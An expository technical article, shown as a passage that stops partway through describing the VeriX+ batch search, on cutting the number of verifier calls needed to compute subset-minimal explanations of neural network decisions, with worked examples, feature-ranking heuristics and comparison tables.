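# Reducing verifier calls when computing subset-minimal explanations of neural networks

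## What the verifier is asked and what a minimal explanation guarantees

A subset-minimal explanation of a neural network's decision is a set of input features that, when held at their current values, guarantee the decision under every allowed change to the other features. Removing any single feature from the set breaks this guarantee. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the features are pixels, and an explanation might be a set of pixels that guarantees the answer "3" under every allowed change to the rest of the image. Programs called verifiers can prove such guarantees. Computing one explanation usually takes hundreds of verifier calls, and the running time of a single call can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so much of the research on these explanations has tried to reduce the number of calls or make each one faster.

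Better-known explanation methods, such as LIME, do not prove that their explanations are correct. LIME perturbs an input, records how the output changes, and ranks the features by apparent influence. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) compared such heuristics with their own verified method. The heuristics finished quickly, but the sets of features they produced were very often wrong, because changing other features could still flip the decision.

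### A ReLU classifier and a question about it

A neural network classifier passes a list of numbers, called features, through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adds a constant. Neurons in the hidden layers then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. The last layer produces one score per class, and the decision is the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score compared with a threshold is enough.

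A small example of that kind will recur throughout. It has eight features, x1 to x8, with weights 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The score is the weighted sum minus 14.5, and the decision is "accept" while the score is above 0. In the input that needs explaining every feature has the value 1, which gives a score of 21 − 14.5 = 6.5, and each feature may vary between 0 and 1. (No feature goes below 0, so a ReLU on each of them would change nothing. The example is a ReLU network, if a trivial one.)

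Each call to the verifier specifies which features to free, meaning that they may take any allowed value, while the others keep their values. The verifier checks whether the decision holds for every resulting input by searching for a counterexample, an allowed input on which the decision changes. Bassan and Katz write the query as a triple ⟨P, N, Q⟩, where P describes the allowed inputs, N is the network and Q is the condition that the decision is different. The verifier looks for an input that satisfies P and whose output satisfies Q. If none exists, it returns UNSAT ("unsatisfiable"), which proves that the decision holds. If one exists, it returns SAT and the counterexample.

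The third possible answer is "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. A complete verifier never returns 0 given unlimited time. In practice everyone sets a time limit, so even a complete verifier sometimes returns 0.

The example doesn't need a verifier. All features start at their maximum, so freeing a feature can only lower the score, and the worst case sets every free feature to 0. The score then falls by the sum of the free features' weights, so a set of features can be freed exactly when its weights sum to less than 6.5. Freeing x1 to x5 lowers the score by at most 6, which leaves at least 0.5, so the decision holds. Freeing x8 alone can lower the score by 7, and the input with x8 = 0 is a counterexample.

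### Sufficient, minimal, minimum, contrastive

Let $v$ be the input, $c = N(v)$ the decision, $F$ the set of all features and $D$ the set of allowed inputs. For a set $A$ of free features, let $D_A$ contain the allowed inputs that differ from $v$ only within $A$:

$$D_A = \{x \in D : x_i = v_i \text{ for every } i \notin A\}.$$

A set $E$ of features is *sufficient* if one can free everything outside it:

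$$N(x) = c \quad \text{for every } x \in D_{F \setminus E}.$$

The set of all features is always sufficient and says nothing of interest. A *minimal* explanation is a sufficient set from which no single feature can go. For each $j \in E$ there has to be a counterexample once $j$ is free as well:

$$\text{for every } j \in E \text{ there is an } x \in D_{(F \setminus E) \cup \{j\}} \text{ with } N(x) \neq c.$$

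A finished minimal explanation with $k$ features rests on one proof and $k$ counterexamples, one for each feature. A *minimum* explanation is a sufficient set with the fewest possible features. A set $C$ is *contrastive* if changing only the features in $C$ can alter the decision, that is, if $N(x) \neq c$ for some $x \in D_C$. Sufficient sets are also called "abductive explanations" (often only when minimal), "prime implicants" or "sufficient reasons".

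A minimal explanation is not always a minimum one, as the example shows. The set {x6, x7, x8} is sufficient because the free features, x1 to x5, weigh 6 together, which is below 6.5. It is also minimal, because freeing its lightest feature, x6, with weight 3, would raise the free weight to 9, and freeing x7 or x8 instead would raise it further. The set {x1, x2, x3, x5, x6, x8} is sufficient too, since the free features, x4 and x7, also weigh 6. Its lightest features weigh 1 each, and freeing even one of them would raise the free weight to 7, so this set is also minimal, although it has six features and the first has three.

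Both sets have the same guarantee, and a verifier would certify either. Only the first is a minimum explanation. The kept weights must sum to at least 15, and the two heaviest features reach only 12, so any explanation needs at least three features. A minimal explanation contains no feature that is redundant given the others, but it need not be short or unique.

The guarantee also depends on $D$. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) lets each free feature range over its whole domain, from a lower limit $l_i$ to an upper limit $u_i$. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) restricts the inputs to a ball of radius ε around $v$. Most of this work measures distance by the largest change to any one feature, which makes the ball a box in which each free feature may move by at most ε.

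Letting the features outside the explanation take any value in the domain gives a stronger guarantee than restricting them to a smaller region. This guarantee is hard to meet for images, because freely changing most of the pixels can turn one digit into another. De Palma and colleagues call the restriction necessary for meaningful explanations of complex models.

A smaller ball makes more sets sufficient. If the features in the example may move by at most 0.5, a free feature can lower the score by at most half its weight, so the limit on the free weights rises from 6.5 to 13, and {x5, x8} is enough. At ε = 0.3, all eight features together can lower the score by only 6.3. The empty set is then sufficient, which means only that no change within that distance alters the decision. An explanation may therefore be short because ε is small, so a reader needs to know ε to interpret its length.

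### The property behind every shortcut

All the methods for saving verifier calls rely on the fact that if freeing a set of features succeeds, freeing any of its subsets also succeeds. So if freeing a set fails, freeing any set that contains it fails too.

To prove this, let $A'$ be a subset of $A$. An input in $D_{A'}$ agrees with $v$ on every feature outside $A'$, and therefore on every feature outside $A$, so $D_{A'} \subseteq D_A$. If the decision holds on all of $D_A$, it therefore holds on all of $D_{A'}$, and any counterexample in $D_{A'}$ is also a counterexample in $D_A$.

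The argument requires only that $D$ stays the same from call to call, so it isn't specific to ReLUs or even to neural networks. It implies that a minimal explanation $E$ contains no smaller sufficient set, even though the definition of minimality only tests the removal of single features. Suppose a subset $E'$ of $E$ were sufficient and lacked some feature $j$ of $E$. Then $E$ without $j$ would contain $E'$ and would also be sufficient, contradicting the minimality of $E$.

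Contrastive sets profit in the same way. Every explanation contains at least one member of every contrastive set, because an explanation that missed one entirely would leave all of its members free, and with them the power to change the decision. (Lower bounds on the size of the smallest explanation come from this.)

One verifier answer can make many other calls unnecessary. A proof for a large free set also holds for all its subsets, and a counterexample for a small free set also applies to all its supersets. An unknown result doesn't carry over to other sets.

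The property does not guarantee that features that can be freed separately can also be freed together. In the example, one can free either x6 or x7 alone, but freeing both fails because their weights sum to 8. Whether a feature can be freed depends on which others are already free, so two runs that try the same features in different orders can end with three features or six.

### How a verifier finds its answer

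Most current verifiers use branch and bound, which *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presents as a common framework for several older methods. The decision holds if the margin, the score of class $c$ minus the highest other score, stays above 0 over the whole region. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by pushing ranges of values through the network layer by layer. A positive bound proves that the decision holds. Otherwise, the verifier tries concrete inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it picks a ReLU that could be either active or inactive, splits the problem into those two cases, and bounds the margin in each. It drops the cases with a positive bound and keeps splitting the others until no case remains, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

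The toy network of Bunel and colleagues shows why splitting helps. It has two inputs, p and q, each between −2 and 2, and the output y = −ReLU(p + q) − ReLU(−p − q). The task is to prove that y stays above −5. Taken separately, each ReLU can output anything from 0 to 4, which gives y ≥ −8, too weak a bound to prove this. The bound is loose because it lets both ReLUs output 4 at once, which no input can cause. Splitting on the first ReLU gives two cases. If it is active, p + q is at least 0, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and y ≥ −4. If it is inactive, it outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 4, so again y ≥ −4, which completes the proof.

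Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and the verifier only has to solve a linear program, which takes polynomial time. But $n$ ReLUs can produce up to $2^n$ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. The verifier could finish because it only occasionally split a ReLU into its two states. The worst case is a poor predictor of the typical one, but nobody knows how to rule it out.

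Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A "yes" answer has a certificate that one can check quickly, and a fast method for deciding the question would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which none has been found in decades. Katz and colleagues gave the first proof, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). The original proof used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that its numbers can be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active, which one can check by solving a linear program.

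The hardness half of the proof turns 3SAT, a logic problem, into a network. Inputs represent true-or-false variables, and ReLUs check the clauses. A small gadget rules out input values between 0 and 1 by computing |x − ½| − ½, which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

Simplifying the network does not make the verifier's query much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, although it becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is capped. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove the same hardness for deep networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer, even for box-shaped regions. A query with only four free features can therefore be hard if the network is deep and complicated enough.

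Queries usually get harder as more features are freed. With nothing free, every ReLU has a known state and one evaluation of the network gives the answer. Each additional free feature widens the ranges of the ReLUs' inputs, so more ReLUs could be in either state, the bounds loosen, and the verifier needs more splits. Bunel and colleagues found that difficulty depends on ε as well as on the size of the network. Bassan and Katz describe the same effect within a single run, where the verifier slows down as the free set grows, while queries with only one free feature are fast. But when most of an input is free, counterexamples can be so common that the verifier's first guess is one and it doesn't need to branch. The slowest calls are probably near the boundary, where a proof only just holds or counterexamples are rare.

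### What an explanation costs

Building explanations from such calls goes back to Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They encoded the network as a set of constraints, gave it to a general-purpose solver, and tried to drop the features one at a time, with one call for each.

The networks tested had a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. On twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, the better of the two kinds of solver tested (mixed integer linear programming) found a minimal explanation in under a second on average. Finding a minimum explanation, one with the fewest possible features, is harder than NP under the usual assumptions, and the same solver failed to finish three of the twelve datasets in the half hour allowed for each. Where it did finish, the minimum explanations were only modestly smaller.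 On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, they averaged 9.4 features, compared with 11.4 for minimal explanations.

They also tried 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, using networks of 15 or 20 neurons that distinguished only two digits. A minimal explanation took about 53 seconds to compute on average and kept about 64% of the pixels. SMT solvers, the other kind they tried, produced none within an hour, and no solver produced a minimum explanation.

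Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2018, but methods for computing explanations have improved less. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods could compute explanations with proven minimality only for networks of 20 to 60 ReLUs. Their method handles networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, but it leaves some features unknown.

The total time is a sum over the calls. With $m$ calls that take $t_1, \dots, t_m$ seconds,

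$$T = t_1 + \dots + t_m = m \cdot \bar{t},$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the average time per call. The 53 seconds of Ignatiev and colleagues, spread over 784 calls, come to about 0.07 seconds each. If every one of those calls ran into a 60-second limit instead, the same pass over the image would take 13 hours.

The number of calls $m$ and the average time per call can move in opposite directions, so $m$ alone does not determine the total time. Suppose one call frees x1 to x5 together, replacing five calls that free them one by one. The number of calls falls, but the average time tends to rise because the easy early calls are gone and the hardest one remains. If the joint call succeeds, the total time still falls, since that call is identical to the last of the five. If it fails, it was an extra call with more free features than the first single-feature calls would have had.

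De Palma and colleagues found that a binary search over groups of features cut the average time per explanation from 183 seconds to 65 on a digit network with 20 ReLUs. On a network with 230,000 ReLUs, the same kind of search took 9,165 seconds, compared with 7,980 for the plain pass. The second comparison covers only three images and counts unknown features separately, so the exact gap deserves little weight. They attribute the slowdown to the size of the explanations. When many features have to stay, most groups contain at least one of them, so the search ends up testing single features and makes more verifier calls than the plain pass.

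Extra verifier calls can also save more work than they add. After each counterexample, Bassan and Katz fix the free features at their values in the counterexample and test the remaining features one at a time, varying only that feature in each query. These queries take very little computation, and this method reduced the number of undecided features more than any other speed-up they tested.

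## Testing one feature at a time, and choosing the order

The simplest way to compute a minimal explanation, used by Ignatiev and colleagues, makes one verifier call per feature. In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) applied this method to larger image classifiers with Marabou, a verifier built for neural networks. Their system became the usual baseline for later work.

The procedure is adapted from a 1991 method for linear programs, which looks for a minimal set of constraints that no solution can satisfy together. Explanations have the same form because holding a feature at its value is a constraint, and a set of features is sufficient when these constraints rule out every input with a different decision.

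### Why one pass is enough

The procedure, known as the deletion algorithm, keeps two sets, the free set $A$ and the explanation $E$, both empty at the start.

1. Take the next feature $i$ in the order.
2. Ask the verifier whether the decision holds when $A \cup \{i\}$ is free and everything else keeps its value.
3. If the verifier returns a proof, add $i$ to $A$. If it returns a counterexample, add $i$ to $E$.
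4. Go back to step 1 until no feature remains, then return $E$.

With $m$ features this takes exactly $m$ calls. Suppose for now that every call ends in a proof or a counterexample.

The result is sufficient because $A$ grows only after a proof for the whole enlarged set. At the end, $A$ contains every feature outside $E$, so the last proof covers all of them.

Minimality needs more care. The verifier tests an early feature while few others are free, and the free set usually keeps growing afterwards, so one might worry that a feature kept early has become removable by the end. Let $j$ be a kept feature and $A_j$ the free set at the moment the algorithm tried it. The verifier found a counterexample $x$ in $D_{A_j \cup \{j\}}$. Since $A_j \subseteq A$,

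$$x \in D_{A_j \cup \{j\}} \subseteq D_{A \cup \{j\}},$$

so the same $x$ still changes the decision when $j$ joins the final free set. This holds for every kept feature, and a second pass would therefore remove nothing. (The proof by Wu, Wu and Barrett goes by contradiction and uses this inclusion without stating it.)

A pass that keeps $k$ features produces $m - k$ proofs, but the finished explanation needs only the last one. The algorithm needs the earlier proofs only because there is no way to tell in advance which large set it can free. Batch search aims to avoid the calls that produce them.

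If the verifier stops without an answer for a feature, VeriX keeps that feature in the explanation, which remains sufficient but may no longer be minimal. Wu, Wu and Barrett measured how much larger explanations can become by replacing Marabou's full search with DeepPoly, which only propagates bounds and never splits into cases. On handwritten digits (MNIST), with each pixel allowed to change by 5% of its range, the average explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. On photographs of traffic signs (GTSRB), with only 0.5% allowed, the average explanation grew from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels and the time hardly changed. They attribute the difference between the datasets to the size of the allowed change, since bounds alone settle most queries when it is small.

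A full pass is slow even when each check is quick. In another of their tests, at ε = 3%, a check on a small fully connected digit network took 0.013 seconds on average, and a whole explanation took 161 seconds. On a convolutional network, a check took 0.48 seconds and an explanation took 83 minutes.

### The same calls, three features or six

In the eight-feature example, a set can be free as long as its weights sum to less than 6.5. The table shows two passes, one from the lightest feature to the heaviest and one from the heaviest to the lightest. "Weight tested" is the total weight of the free set with the new feature added.

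| Call | Lightest first | Weight tested | Result | Heaviest first | Weight tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | 1 | free | x8 | 7 | keep |
| 2 | x2 | 2 | free | x7 | 5 | free |
| 3 | x3 | 3 | free | x6 | 8 | keep |
| 4 | x4 | 4 | free | x5 | 7 | keep |
| 5 | x5 | 6 | free | x4 | 6 | free |
| 6 | x6 | 9 | keep | x3 | 7 | keep |
| 7 | x7 | 11 | keep | x2 | 7 | keep |
| 8 | x8 | 13 | keep | x1 | 7 | keep |

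Both passes make eight calls. The first keeps x6, x7 and x8. The second keeps six features because x7 immediately uses up 5 of the 6.5 units, which leaves room for only one light feature.

The order will also matter for testing features in batches. In lightest-first order, the five features that can be free are adjacent, so one call could free them all. In heaviest-first order, x7 and x4 are separated, and a batch containing either one and its neighbors fails.

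Some order always leads to a minimum explanation. One such order tests all the features outside a minimum explanation first, in any sequence. Freeing them all together preserves the decision, so freeing them one by one does too, and the pass then has to keep every remaining feature. The same argument shows that every minimal explanation results from some order. Eight features have 40,320 possible orders, and picking the best one is as hard as finding a minimum explanation directly. In practice, one ranks the features by a score that is quick to compute, hoping to start with those that can be freed.

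### Four ways to rank the features

A bad ranking can at most make the explanation longer or the run slower. It can't make the explanation wrong, because the verifier still checks every feature and the proof above holds for any order. A heuristic without guarantees is therefore safe to use for the ranking.

**LIME weights.** One can sort the features by the influence LIME assigns them, smallest first. This requires one LIME run, which took about 9 seconds on a digit image for Wu, Wu and Barrett, who used LIME only as a competing explainer. LIME's samples have the advantage of changing many features together, but the changes don't match the region that the verifier will check. None of the size comparisons below includes this order.

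**Sensitivity (VeriX).** Let $f_r(x)$ be the network's score for class $r$, and let $v^{(i)}$ be the input $v$ with feature $i$ replaced by another value. The sensitivity of feature $i$ is

$$s_i = f_c(v) - f_c(v^{(i)}).$$

The replacement value is either 0 (deletion) or the feature's upper limit minus its current value (inversion). VeriX tries the least sensitive features first. Computing all the sensitivities takes one network evaluation per feature, plus one for the original image, and no verifier calls.

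Wu, Wu and Barrett used deletion for traffic signs and inversion for digits. Most of a digit image is black background, and deleting black pixels would change nothing, even though they matter to the decision. In their explanation of a handwritten "2", some of the necessary pixels are black, and turning them white could change the digit into a "0" or a "3".

**A lower bound on the predicted class (VeriX+).** The successor system comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*. They objected that deletion and inversion ignore ε, although the explanation depends on it. Their score for feature $i$ is a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that feature varies, by at most ε:

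$$\ell_i \le \min_{x \in D_{\{i\}}} f_c(x).$$

VeriX+ tries the features with the highest bounds first. Each bound takes one run of bound propagation, and the runs for all the features can go in parallel. VeriX+ computes the bounds with methods including interval bound propagation (IBP), which records only a lowest and highest value for each neuron, and CROWN, which bounds the neurons by linear functions of the input and is usually tighter. VeriX+ also considered the other output bounds, but found by experiment that the lower bound for the predicted class alone ranked the features best.

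The change matters most when pixels have intermediate values. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.9 and lowers the score by 1 per unit of change, while another has the value 0.1 and lowers it by 5 per unit. Deleting the first lowers the score by 0.9 and deleting the second lowers it by 0.5, so VeriX would try the second first. But if each pixel may move by only 0.01, the first can lower the score by 0.01 and the second by 0.05, so VeriX+ would try them in the opposite order. Inversion has a similar flaw, since it leaves a pixel at exactly half brightness unchanged and so gives it a sensitivity of 0. This flaw matters less on digits because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and inversion moves them all by about the same amount.

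**A lower bound on the gap (FaVeX).** FaVeX, the system of De Palma and colleagues, replaces the predicted class's score with its lead over the closest rival:

$$g_i \le \min_{x \in D_{\{i\}}} \; \min_{r \neq c} \bigl( f_c(x) - f_r(x) \bigr).$$

The verifier has to bound this lead, and the predicted class's score alone doesn't determine whether the lead stays above 0. Suppose the predicted class scores 5 and its only rival scores 3. Freeing feature p can lower both scores by 2 together, which leaves a lead of 2. Freeing q lowers the predicted class's score by 0.5 but raises the rival's by 1.4, which leaves a lead of 0.1. VeriX+ compares the predicted class's scores, 3 for p and 4.5 for q, and tries q first. FaVeX compares the leads, 2 and 0.1, and tries p first, which is the safer choice.

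This again takes one bound-propagation run per feature, with many of the runs done in parallel on a graphics processor. De Palma and colleagues tested two versions. FaVeX-IBP uses the intervals, which are quick to compute, and α-FaVeX uses α-CROWN, which tunes CROWN's linear functions to tighten the bounds.

In the eight-feature example, sorting the features by sensitivity or by either kind of bound puts them in order of weight. This is because there is a single score, each feature contributes to it separately, and every feature starts at 1.

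### What the order does to the size

Wu, Wu and Barrett compared the sensitivity order with 100 random orders by running VeriX on each of the first ten MNIST test images. The sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation, often by a wide margin. In their wider comparison, explanations on MNIST averaged 180.6 pixels with the sensitivity order and 294.2 with random orders. On GTSRB the averages were 357.0 and 383.5, a reduction of only 7%.

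Runs with the sensitivity order took slightly longer, 175 seconds instead of 157 on MNIST, although they had the same number of features to test. This is probably because a better order frees more pixels, and queries with more free pixels are usually harder.

Wu, Li and colleagues then compared the sensitivity order with their own, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. They left out images on which no change within ε could alter the decision, because the explanation for such an image is empty. The third dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small colour photographs in ten classes. FC stands for a fully connected network and CNN for a convolutional one. Sizes are average numbers of pixels.

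| Network | VeriX order | VeriX+ order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 186.7 | 179.5 | 4% |
| MNIST-CNN | 105.7 | 100.8 | 5% |
| GTSRB-FC | 529.4 | 333.6 | 37% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 569.0 | 355.8 | 37% |
| CIFAR10-FC | 588.9 | 465.8 | 21% |
| CIFAR10-CNN | 664.8 | 553.5 | 17% |

The gain is large on colour photographs and small on digits. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) suggested in an earlier version of the work, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that the digit explanations were already close to the smallest possible, but they gave no lower bound to test this. De Palma and colleagues later made explanations about a fifth smaller on other digit networks with the same change of order, so the suggestion can't be true of MNIST in general. The difference in pixel values described above is at least as plausible a reason for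 the small gain.

A second experiment by Wu, Li and colleagues compared the VeriX+ order with no ranking, which takes pixels in the order the image stores them. Both runs used the same batch search. The VeriX+ order reduced the average explanation from 461.2 pixels to 251.6 on GTSRB-FC and from 265.3 to 167.8 on MNIST-FC. A competing method that sorts by sensitivity kept 464.3 pixels on GTSRB-FC, slightly more than the unranked run. That method searches differently, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the weak result against random orders. Both results suggest that, on traffic signs, sorting by sensitivity is little better than not sorting.

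De Palma and colleagues tested the rankings most directly, running all of them with the same search and the same verifier. Their two fully connected networks have 20 and 100 ReLUs. For colour images, CNN-3 has about 24,600 ReLUs and CNN-7 has about 230,000. Bold marks the smallest average in each row.

| Network and dataset | Images | VeriX | VeriX+ | FaVeX-IBP | α-FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
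| FC, 20 ReLUs, MNIST | 100 | 91.26 | 72.08 | **70.90** | 79.85 |
| FC, 20 ReLUs, GTSRB | 100 | 737.02 | 357.26 | 355.52 | **352.26** |
| FC, 100 ReLUs, MNIST | 100 | 94.02 | **77.46** | 82.74 | 102.35 |
| FC, 100 ReLUs, GTSRB | 100 | 851.64 | 289.56 | 287.25 | **287.02** |
| FC, 100 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 310.56 | 222.66 | 220.96 | **204.23** |
| CNN-3, MNIST | 10 | 282.80 | **247.40** | 254.70 | 289.90 |
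| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 765.50 | 468.90 | 466.40 | **462.10** |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 3 | 547.00 | **429.33** | 456.67 | 552.33 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 945.00 | 735.67 | **729.33** | 733.33 |

No order is best on every network. On colour images, the two rankings by gap beat the VeriX+ order by at most 8%. On digits, the VeriX+ order is best on three of the four networks. On those same three, α-FaVeX, which combines the verifier's own criterion with the tightest bounds, is the worst of the four orders.

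De Palma and colleagues note, without explaining why, that rankings based on IBP do better on MNIST. IBP's looseness may help, though nobody seems to have tested this. IBP adds up a pixel's effects along all the paths through the network without letting them cancel. Effects that cancel while every other pixel is fixed may no longer cancel once hundreds of them are free, so a tight bound for one pixel on its own could be a worse guide to its effect when the others vary too.

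Based on the table, VeriX+ and FaVeX-IBP seem to be the better choices for someone who can't try several orders. Both stay within about 9% of the best result in every row. α-FaVeX is up to 32% above the best, and the VeriX order reaches almost three times the best on GTSRB. The CNN-7 rows use three images each, so the rankings in them could easily change.

For the two convolutional networks, the sizes also include unknown features, which the algorithm kept without finding a counterexample. The order affects the number of unknown features. On CNN-3 with CIFAR-10, α-FaVeX kept 462.1 features and found counterexamples for 210.4 of them, while VeriX+ kept 468.9 and found counterexamples for 262.0. Many users would probably prefer the VeriX+ explanation because, although it is 1% longer, counterexamples justify keeping many more of its features.

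### Why no ranking guarantees a minimum

Testing the lightest features first gave a minimum explanation in the eight-feature example because the weights add up, so any k features weigh at least as much as the k lightest. When features interact, a score computed for each feature separately can be misleading, even if it is exact.

Take four features a, b1, b2 and b3, all with the value 1 and free to vary between 0 and 1, and the score

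$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \bigl( \max(a, b_i) + 0.1\, b_i \bigr) - 2.4,$$

which is 0.9 at the start. (A ReLU network can compute the maximum, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).) Freeing a alone costs nothing, because every b still has the value 1. Freeing one of the b's alone costs 0.1. An exact ranking by single-feature effect therefore puts a first.

After that, freeing any b can use up 1.1, more than the 0.9 available, so the pass has to keep all three. If it had started with the b's, it could have freed them all using a total of 0.3 and kept only a. The gap grows without limit as the number of b's increases and the extra weights shrink. With a hundred b's, for example, the pass could keep a hundred features in one order and only one in the other.

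Sensitivity and both lower bounds would have this problem, because they vary one feature and hold the rest fixed. LIME would probably avoid it, because its samples often lower a together with some of the b's, which would show that a matters most. One could also recompute the scores during the pass, with the current free set already varying, but each recomputation requires another round of bound propagation over all the remaining features. FAME, a more recent method, does not need an order.

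### Up to nine solver runs in one check

So far each check has counted as one verifier call, but some verifiers need several. In VeriX and VeriX+, each call to Marabou looks for an input on which one particular other class scores higher than the predicted class. With ten classes, proving that the decision holds takes nine calls, one for each other class, but a single call that finds such an input is enough to show that it doesn't hold.

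The order of the rivals therefore makes no difference when a check succeeds, but a good order can save up to eight runs when a check fails. VeriX checked the rivals in no particular order. Wu, Li and colleagues sort them by their scores on the original input, highest first, because a small change to the image is most likely to produce the class with the second-highest score. The check stops at the first counterexample. It also stops if the solver can't reach an answer for a rival, and the algorithm then keeps the feature.

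One can work out how much this could save. A pass over $m$ features that keeps $k$ of them has $m - k$ successful checks with nine runs each. Each of the $k$ failed checks takes between one run and nine. The total number of runs is then between

$$9(m-k) + k = 9m - 8k \quad \text{and} \quad 9m,$$

so sorting the rivals can remove at most a fraction $8k/9m$ of the runs. The longer the explanation, the more there is to save. The next table sets this ceiling beside the average times per explanation that Wu, Li and colleagues measured, with the VeriX order and one feature at a time. The digit images have 784 pixels and the others 1,024.

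| Network | Pixels kept | Most that sorting could save | Time unsorted (s) | Time sorted (s) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 186.7 | 21% | 92.3 | 81.4 | 12% |
| MNIST-CNN | 105.7 | 12% | 439.2 | 398.9 | 9% |
| GTSRB-FC | 529.4 | 46% | 614.9 | 488.0 | 21% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 569.0 | 49% | 1,897.6 | 1,312.7 | 31% |
| CIFAR10-FC | 588.9 | 51% | 438.0 | 357.7 | 18% |
| CIFAR10-CNN | 664.8 | 58% | 1,617.0 | 1,033.5 | 36% |

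The ceiling is in verifier runs and the last column is in time, so the two needn't agree closely, but the savings are smallest on digits, where explanations are short. The explanations don't change. Saving a third of the time on the largest networks is a good result for a method that takes one sort per image.

The savings stay below the ceiling partly because the unsorted sequence sometimes already has the right rival near the front, and partly because the sorted sequence can't always have it first. Wu, Wu and Barrett marked the pixels in an explanation of a "1" by the class of their counterexamples. Some pixels ruled out an "8", others a "5" and others a "2", but a single ranking can put only one of those classes first.

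Networks with a single output, such as TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway, have no rivals to sort. In Wu, Wu and Barrett's tests on small fully connected networks, an explanation took 115 seconds for a TaxiNet image and 161 for a digit, even though the TaxiNet images had almost twice as many pixels and each check took longer. They attribute the shorter time to the absence of rivals. Sorting the rivals also doesn't help when the verifier bounds the smallest gap to all of them at once, as the one in FaVeX does.

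An order of features that gives smaller explanations doesn't always save time, partly because freeing a pixel takes nine solver runs, while keeping a pixel may take only one. On GTSRB-CNN, the VeriX+ order reduced the explanation from 569.0 pixels to 355.8, which adds about 1,700 runs to the minimum total. The average time with sorted rivals rose from 1,313 seconds to 1,431. It also rose on CIFAR10-CNN, from 1,034 seconds to 1,153, but fell on the other four networks. With a batch search, where one successful check can free many pixels, the same change of order cut the time on GTSRB-CNN from 394 seconds to 251.

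## Testing features in batches: binary search and QuickXplain

A batch call frees several features at once, in addition to those already free. If the verifier proves that the decision still holds, the whole batch joins the free set, and one call replaces several. If it finds a counterexample, at least one feature in the batch must stay fixed, and the search continues within the batch to find which.

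The searches below choose batches differently, but they all follow the rules that made deletion correct. They free features only after a proof that covers the whole enlarged free set, and they keep a feature only after the verifier finds a counterexample that changes only that feature and features that end up free. The result is therefore sufficient and minimal, as long as the verifier answers every call on a single feature.

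### Searching for the next feature that has to stay

A perfect order would put all the removable features first. The answers in a deletion pass would then change from proof to counterexample exactly once, and a binary search could find that point in about log₂ m calls. Real orders produce several changes, so Bassan and Katz repeat the search once for each feature that has to stay.

Each search goes through the unsettled features in order, first checking whether the first half can be freed together. If the verifier proves that they can, the search moves on to the later half. If it finds a counterexample, the search continues within the earlier half. The search ends at a feature j where the unsettled features before j can be freed together, but not with j included. The algorithm keeps j, and the next search covers only the features after it. This is sound because if freeing a stretch of the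 order fails, freeing any longer stretch containing it also fails.

In the eight-feature example, the weights of the free features must sum to less than 6.5. With the lightest features first, the search tests x1 to x4 (weight 4, a proof), x1 to x6 (weight 9, a counterexample) and x1 to x5 (weight 6, a proof), so x6 has to stay in the explanation. x7 and x8 then take one call each, for a total of five calls, compared with eight for deletion. With the heaviest features first, six features have to stay and the same procedure takes 12 calls.

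Bassan and Katz switched off their speed-ups one at a time to see what each contributed. Binary search did the most to shrink the explanation early in a run, which matters if the run may hit its time limit.

*Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method called dichotomic search. Wu, Li and colleagues object that it wastes calls by going back to the start after each kept feature. With 784 features left, one search can take ten calls. If many features have to stay, using up to ten calls for each soon takes more calls than testing every feature once.

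Running several verifier calls at the same time can shorten the wait. Deletion is hard to run in parallel because each query depends on the previous answer, but a binary search can test several cut points at once. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes SwiftCXp, a search of this kind for contrastive sets. SwiftCXp splits the ordered features into chunks, checks them in parallel on several processors, and then narrows the search to the chunk where the answer changes. Izza and colleagues also have a parallel version for explanations.

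Testing nine cut points at once on nine processors makes the search only about three times faster. The nine points divide the remaining range into ten parts, so three rounds are enough for 784 features, where a single processor needs up to ten. The total number of calls rises from 10 to 27.

### Halving without starting over

The search in VeriX+ stays close to where it last found something. It handles a batch as follows.

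1. Split the batch into two halves, keeping the order, and test the earlier half.
2. If the earlier half passes, free it and test the later half. If that passes too, free it as well. If it fails, go back to step 1 with the later half as the batch.
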